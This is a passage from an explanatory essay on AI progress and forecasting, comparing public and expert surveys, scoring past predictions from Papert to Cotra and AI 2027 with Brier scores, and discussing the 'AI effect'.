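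GPT-5 performed about as well as the trend predicted. Epoch AI estimated that its 50% time horizon was 25 times GPT-4's, and that GPT-4's had been 36 times GPT-3's. GPT-4 came out about 33 months after GPT-3, and GPT-5 about 29 months after GPT-4, so the horizon doubled every 6.4 months in the first period and every 6.2 months in the second. METR (2025) thought progress might even have been faster than the long-term trend. Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress* reported that GPT-5 ranked first in every category on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), but considered the model a solid step rather than a leap.

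GPT-5 felt like a small advance partly because OpenAI had released other models since GPT-4. People who had last used GPT-4 got a model with 25 times the horizon, but for those who had used o3 since April, the horizon was only about 1.5 times as long on METR's original tasks, a difference within the margin of error. The newsletter Understanding AI argued that OpenAI should have used the name GPT-5 for o1, its first reasoning model, which had been a dramatic improvement. If it had, the same models might have given people a very different impression of progress.

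Wildeford concluded in *GPT-5* that the model disappointed only people with unrealistic expectations. This is a fair judgment of the trend, but it understates OpenAI's responsibility, since the company had encouraged those expectations with its talk of an expert in any topic. The belief that progress had stopped was a larger error. By November 2026 the best public models had a time horizon of 27 hours, about 12 times GPT-5's, though METR measured it on newer tasks.

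### Comparing the public with experts

Pew asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts whether AI "today" would do a job better than, worse than or about as well as the people who do it for a living. It ran the surveys between August and October 2024. The experts were people living in the United States who had written for or spoken at AI conferences. These are some of the results:

| Task | Public: AI better | Experts: AI better | Public: not sure | Experts: not sure |
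|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving someone somewhere | 19% | 51% | 23% | 5% |
| Providing customer service | 19% | 42% | 16% | 4% |
| Making a medical diagnosis | 26% | 41% | 26% | 9% |
| Writing a news story | 19% | 33% | 20% | 4% |
| Writing a song | 14% | 16% | 23% | 6% |

Some of the gap between the public and the experts reflects uncertainty rather than disagreement. Leaving out people who were not sure or didn't answer, 35% of the public and 46% of the experts thought AI was better at diagnosis, which narrows the gap from 15 points to about 10. The gap on driving remains large, with 25% of the public and 54% of the experts thinking AI was better.

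The difference doesn't show that the public was wrong. Researchers who build language models may know little about hospitals, and 31% of the experts thought AI was worse than doctors at diagnosis. The question is also too broad to check against evidence, because respondents could reasonably have had in mind either how well a model diagnoses by itself or how well it helps people who use it. In the Oxford trial, models given complete descriptions of patients usually named a relevant condition, but people who used the same models did no better than people who didn't.

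Brauner and colleagues instead asked what people expect of AI in the next ten years. About 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts each rated 15 statements from a list of 71, such as that AI will create many jobs or will act according to moral concepts. They rated how likely each statement was to come true on a six-point scale, which the researchers converted to a scale from −100 to +100. The public's average was 12.7 and the experts' was 25.2. Both are slightly above the midpoint of zero, and neither is a probability.

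The experts gave higher ratings on average, but the public gave higher ratings than the experts to statements that AI will destroy humanity, make people lonely and escape human control. The experts gave higher ratings to statements that AI will improve health, favour certain groups of people and become humorous. The two groups still largely agreed on which statements were more likely than others, with a correlation of 0.73.

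The experts' ratings also varied more from statement to statement than the public's, which Brauner and colleagues interpret as a more nuanced view. But each statement got only about 25 expert ratings, compared with about 230 from the public. Individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 67 points, so the standard error of a statement's average is roughly 13 points for experts and about 4 for the public. Some of the experts' apparent nuance is therefore noise, and some of the disagreements about particular statements may be too.

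Petrova (2026), in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*, reports that the researchers collected the data in early 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, and that the answers reflect quick emotional reactions more than careful forecasts. The ten-year period ends in 2033, so it is too early to say which group was closer.

Questions about hope and worry don't measure how capable people think AI is, since one person may worry because AI seems unreliable and another because it seems too capable. In the *Large Language Models in the UK* survey, 77% of people were enthusiastic about the benefits of language models and 70% were concerned about the risks, so at least 47% felt both. In Pew's survey, 51% of the public and 15% of the experts were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life.

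What people say in surveys can also differ from what they do. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) compared how often people said they would use AI for simple tasks with how often people actually used it. Almost nobody said they would use it to find another word for "enjoy", but 54% did. More than 21% used it to work out what day is two days after Monday. The study also found that people overestimate how much AI helps with simple tasks, much as the developers in METR's study believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

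## Past forecasts compared with measured results

The predictions in the German survey run to 2033, but the target dates of many older AI forecasts have already arrived. Some of these forecasts can be compared directly with test results. Others, including several famous ones, lacked specific criteria for judging whether they came true.

### Scoring a forecast

A checkable forecast needs a date, a probability and a rule for deciding whether the event happened. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events) when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters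 had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

The usual measure of such a forecast is the Brier score,

(p − o)²,

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. The superforecasters' score on this question is (0.023 − 1)², or 0.95, and the experts' is (0.086 − 1)², or 0.84. Someone who said 50% would have scored 0.25 whatever happened.

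One bad score is weak evidence that a forecaster is poor, since unlikely things sometimes happen. Over many questions, forecasters do best under this formula by stating the probabilities they believe. If a type of event happens 2.3% of the time, a forecaster who always says 2.3% will average 0.022, and any other fixed answer will score worse. Forecasters can also give a range instead of a probability. Their 90% ranges should contain the result about nine times in ten.

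The rule for which results count can matter as much as the forecast. By the end of June 2023, the best score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, was 69.6%. A model that could run code reached 84.3% soon afterwards, but a forecasting contest on MATH did not allow running code, because a short program can solve many of the problems by trying every possible answer.

### The summer project and the President's toe

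*The Summer Vision Project* (Papert, 1966) set out a plan for students to write programs that would divide a picture into likely objects, likely background and "chaos", and describe the shapes and surfaces. The final goal was to name the objects by matching them with a vocabulary of known ones. Programs only became good at naming everyday objects in photographs with the ImageNet contest, more than 45 years later.

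Papert promised "a significant part of a visual system" in one summer, though people often retell his memo as a prediction that a summer would be enough to solve vision. He gave no probability and no test of success, so nobody can score the memo as a forecast. It is still good evidence that vision looked much easier to experts than it was.

The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy made the opposite kind of judgement in an October 2012 post, *The state of Computer Vision and AI* (Karpathy, 2012). The post discussed a photograph of Barack Obama pressing a toe on the scale while an aide weighs himself. Karpathy wrote that to get the joke, a computer would have to recognise Obama and notice that some of the people are reflections in mirrors, among much else. The post's subtitle, "we are really, really far away", gives no date either, so it is hard to say whether Karpathy was wrong.

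Eversberg (2024), in *Revisiting Karpathy's "State of Computer Vision and AI"*, returned to the challenge twelve years later. By then the picture was a poor test, because a model that explains the joke correctly may be repeating what people have written about it. The official caption includes the explanation that Obama "jokingly put his toe on the scale", and Karpathy's list of what a viewer must understand had been online since 2012. A fairer test would use a new, uncaptioned photograph with the same kind of joke. The evaluator would ask about details, such as which of the people are reflections, and then repeat the questions without the picture.

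### Forecasts of mathematics scores

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher whose group had created MATH, paid professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores on four benchmarks on 30 June of each of the next four years. Each question had a $5,000 prize pool. The best score on MATH was then 6.9%, and the forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022. The result was 50.3% (Steinhardt, 2022, *AI forecasting one year in*). On MMLU, the collection of exams, they expected 57.1% and the result was about 68%. Both results were far outside the range the forecasters had thought likely.

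Part of the error could have come from treating percentage points as equal steps, which they aren't near the bottom of a test. The S-shaped curve behind the Epoch index corrects for this. On that scale, the forecast rise from 6.9% to 12.7% is 0.67 units and the measured rise from 6.9% to 50.3% is 2.6 units, so progress was still nearly four times what the forecasters expected.

But the error was so large partly because Google happened to publish the 50.3% result on 30 June 2022, the day the question closed. The previous best was about 7%, so if the question had closed a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high, and the contest might have become an example of people overrating AI.

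Hypermind's software also limited how wide a range forecasters could give. One of them, Eli Lifland, thought a wider range might have covered the MMLU result but very probably not the MATH result. Steinhardt separately paid a forecasting group called Samotsvety to predict 2026 MATH scores without that limit. The score reached in 2022 was around the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

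Results on the contest's two vision benchmarks were closer to the forecasts. Programs improved somewhat faster than expected at recognising actions in short videos, and somewhat more slowly at recognising pictures altered slightly to fool them.

The following year's forecasts were better. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) scored a personal forecast and several others for June 2023. The MATH result was slightly lower than Steinhardt expected, at the 41st percentile of the forecast, and the MMLU result was slightly higher, at the 66th. The public forecasting site Metaculus did about as well. Hypermind's forecasts were again far too low on MMLU. So some forecasters corrected themselves after one large surprise, though two questions can't show much about anyone's skill.

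The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament covered more subjects, and 38 of its 172 questions have been settled. On MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a reading test, experts had given probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% to the scores that models reached. Superforecasters had given 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. AI did better than most participants expected on these three questions and on the Olympiad question. With four unrelated questions, each equally likely to turn out above or below expectations, all four would turn out above one time in 16. That outcome is more likely here because the questions are closely related. Three of the four involve mathematics or exams, and the same improvements in language models raised scores on all four.

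The participants underestimated some technologies, but they overestimated carbon capture from the air. They expected machines to capture at least 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. As individuals, neither experts nor superforecasters beat a formula that continued the existing trend. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which were about slow changes or unlikely events that didn't happen.

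### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys reach many more people than contests, though respondents get no reward for being right. In 2016 AI Impacts, a research group, and its collaborators asked authors at two leading conferences when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 352 of them, or 21%, responded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compares this survey with two later ones. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of machines reaching this level by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in 2022, and by 2047 in 2023, when 2,778 researchers took part. The date moved 13 years earlier between the last two surveys, a period that included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

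These dates depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023, half the researchers gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance, and their combined answer was 17 years away. The other half gave probabilities for fixed years, and their combined answer was 34 years away. The date was 2047 for automating every task but 2116 for automating every occupation, although occupations are made up of tasks. Grace and colleagues asked the questions in the same ways in 2022 and 2023, so the thirteen-year shift probably reflects a real change of mind, but the dates are not precise enough to plan around. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), the date given by a small group who answered in both 2016 and 2019 moved later, from 2062 to 2076, though this change could be due to chance.

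Nobody can check those dates yet, but the surveys also asked about 32 narrower milestones. Levermore (2023) reviewed the 2016 forecasts and judged that researchers had expected nine milestones by then and that ten had happened. The forecasts had a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.21, compared with 0.26 if researchers had predicted that every milestone would take 50% longer. By this measure their timing was about right, although 0.21 is only slightly better than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%. Levermore notes that some judgments about whether a milestone had happened were subjective.

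The 2022 survey's forecasts were less accurate. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that researchers thought AI was years away from writing a high-school history essay, and ChatGPT came out a few months later. The error is larger than it looks because the survey counted a task as feasible if a leading laboratory could do it within a year of deciding to. By that definition, the essay was already feasible when researchers answered. A reader commenting on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey on progress in AI* concluded that the earlier survey's good result had been luck.

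Forecasts were furthest off for mathematics research. In 2023, researchers gave AI a 50% chance of solving a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. In December 2024, the median forecast was still about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, as Todd (2026) recounts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

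A panel that the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying in 2025 came closer. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the median expert gave a 60% chance of AI solving such a problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2040. If OpenAI's solution counts, that forecast has a respectable Brier score of 0.16, but the score doesn't reflect how early the event came. A 60% chance spread evenly over the period is about 4% a year. Todd, who was also on the panel, had put the chance by the end of 2027 at 7%.

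### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

At the end of 2024 the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast the following year, and 421 people did. These are some of the results from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*:

| Question | When asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
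| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

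The forecasters predicted test scores well, but some had less progress left to predict because they answered after OpenAI announced o3 partway through the survey. o3 scored 24% on FrontierMath and 72% on SWE-bench Verified. The forecast of 88% for SWE-bench Verified may have been too high because the faulty tasks that OpenAI's audit found could have limited legitimate scores to about 84%.

The revenue question was also flawed because its starting figure was several months old. The true rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Forecasters who expected revenue to triple would have predicted about $19 billion from that rate, still far below the result.

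Half of AI Digest's readers expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030, but these readers aren't typical of the public or even of AI researchers. A broader group, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, was more cautious about 2026. Between 20 April and 11 May, the institute asked the panel to forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median forecast of 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. A preview of Claude Mythos nearly reached those forecasts before the survey had closed, with a figure of 3.1 hours that METR published on 8 May.

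On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. Cotra gave a 20% chance that it would be less than 15 hours. The record was then just under five hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and within weeks Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and raised it to more than 100 hours.

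So far, Cotra's first forecast looks better than the revision. METR's November figure was 27 hours, three more than Cotra had predicted in January. But METR measured it on new and harder tasks, while Cotra's revised guess was about what models could do on tasks like the old ones, if METR could still measure it. The comparison therefore can't establish how capable the models are, but it does show that a forecaster can overreact to one noisy result, in this case the estimate for Opus 4.6, which had a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

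Cotra had also named five tasks that AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and five harder ones with about a 20% chance. In August *Hurtling through 2026* reviewed all ten. Models had clearly managed two of the easier tasks, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad. They had probably managed a third, making a simple story game. They seemed on track to make a four-minute film, and it was unclear whether any model could organise a child's birthday party. Of the harder tasks, Cotra counted only original mathematics as done, at least in spirit. Planning a wedding for 100 guests was still far off.

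If the film arrives by the end of December, AI will have completed four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones, the number those percentages imply. Cotra still judged progress to be 30 to 50% faster than expected, because AI had completed most of these tasks with more than four months to go. Cotra also warned that the tasks were chosen partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI than ordinary work.

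### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Some forecasts were too optimistic. In October 2016 Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself across the United States by the end of 2017, and none did. Also in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, advised hospitals to stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better within five years. In the Swedish mammography trial, radiologists still decided which women to call back. Hinton was right that programs would get good at reading images, but he mistakenly inferred that the job would disappear. Reading images is only part of a radiologist's work, and someone still has to catch a program's errors.

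AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades four of its five settled forecasts as misses, including Hinton's. The other three misses were that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, that it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The one correct forecast was the Olympiad gold medal. A hit rate of one in five is weak evidence about forecasters in general, because the site collects the most prominent public predictions, and bold claims get more attention than cautious ones.

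Many such forecasts were right about the direction but expected results too early. Turing's prediction about five-minute conversations came true, but long after 2000. Todd thinks that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic over the past 18 months, and that what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. The State of AI Report, written yearly by investors, found the same pattern in its own misses but still counts them as misses, on the grounds that a forecast must be able to be wrong about timing.

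*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over its own development within about two years, allows a more exact comparison because it contains many numerical predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measured progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, progress predicted to take 12 months would take about 18. They later raised the figure to about 75%. They had expected a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best was 74.5%. AI was also speeding up research less than they had predicted. However, OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario.

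### Test scores and effects on work

The forecasts of 2021 and 2022 underrated progress on tests, as did the institute's later panel. Forecasters in the AI Digest survey were close on most tests and too high on one, and Cotra's forecasts for 2025 were too high on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath. These results therefore give only mixed support to the first half of a popular summary, that people underrate progress on tests and overrate its effects on work. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel making a similar point, that models become impressive as fast as the optimists predict but useful only as fast as the sceptics do.

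Forecasts have mostly underestimated AI companies' revenue. Cotra expected the three companies' revenue to reach $17 billion in 2025, a little over half the true figure, and Todd reports that by July OpenAI and Anthropic had passed the $90 billion that superforecasters predicted for the end of 2026. But *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, which used figures from spring 2026 to grade an influential 2024 essay, found AI revenue well behind the roughly $100 billion a year the essay had sketched.

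Forecasters have also underestimated how much people would use AI. Most of the institute's panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the result was 5.7%. Todd says that most forecasters expected no large effect on jobs or economic growth by now, and that there has been none. Those who overestimated the effects on work were mainly people who predicted that AI would replace whole occupations, and few of them answered the surveys.

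Revenue is also a poor measure of how much work AI does. Companies may pay for a tool before they know whether it helps, so the technology could sell as a forecaster predicted without raising output as they expected.

The record is too small and selective to show whether forecasters generally underestimate or overestimate progress. Most of the scored questions concern mathematics, exams or programming, and several contests used the same benchmarks, so one advance can produce many apparent misses. Question writers also prefer tests that current models fail. A score of 7% has far more room to rise than to fall, so on such tests a large surprise will nearly always be an underestimate. There is hardly any record for vision, since Steinhardt's contest included only two vision benchmarks, and forecasters underestimated progress on one and overestimated it on the other.

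The evidence is stronger for the narrower claim that between 2021 and 2026, most forecasters with no special interest in AI underestimated progress on mathematics and programming tests, and that superforecasters were usually further off than AI experts. Todd, whose own forecasts were mostly too slow, says one reason is that it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one, which continued.

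### The "AI effect"

AI researchers have long complained that people stop seeing a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. They call this the AI effect, and chess is the usual example. If people always did this, no result could meet their expectations. But people can also have good reasons to think less of a test after a machine passes it, and two kinds of evidence help distinguish those reasons from a change of standard.

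Whether a critic has moved the standard depends partly on when the objection first appeared. Searle and Block objected to the Turing test four decades before a language model passed it, so people who repeat their arguments today haven't moved the standard. At least one person told Steinhardt's group in 2021 that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond machines. That person would have more to explain if they now called it too easy to matter.

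A model can sometimes pass a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure, as a text-only model did on the chest X-ray questions. Such a shortcut is a reason to distrust the test whoever passes it, and would have been a reason even before any machine did well. This objection is much weaker for a mathematical problem that nobody had solved, because a model can't have memorised the answer.

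People sometimes chose a task as a test because humans who can do it usually have many other abilities too. When a machine does the task without those abilities, it shows that the task doesn't require them. It is then reasonable to want a different test, but people should specify it, because otherwise no one can check whether a later system passes.

Disputes can also arise because a question combined two abilities from the start. Cotra's harder mathematics task was to write, from scratch, a paper that a top journal could publish. By August, AI systems had settled more than a dozen open questions with formally checked proofs or counterexamples, and Cotra announced that the prediction had been proved wrong. Several people replied that models still couldn't explain their work well enough to write the paper. The task's wording supports their objection, though Cotra had mainly been thinking of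 the mathematics. Separate forecasts for finding a proof and writing it up would have avoided this dispute.

People also set a standard in advance for AI forecasting. Lu (2025) compared Brier scores on 464 questions in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* and found that leading models were still significantly worse than a group of experts. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote the same year that the best models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its benchmark, and in August a bot was leading a Metaculus tournament. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville, who has worked with a company that builds such agents, applied the same standard as before and wrote that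 the agents are now close to human performance.
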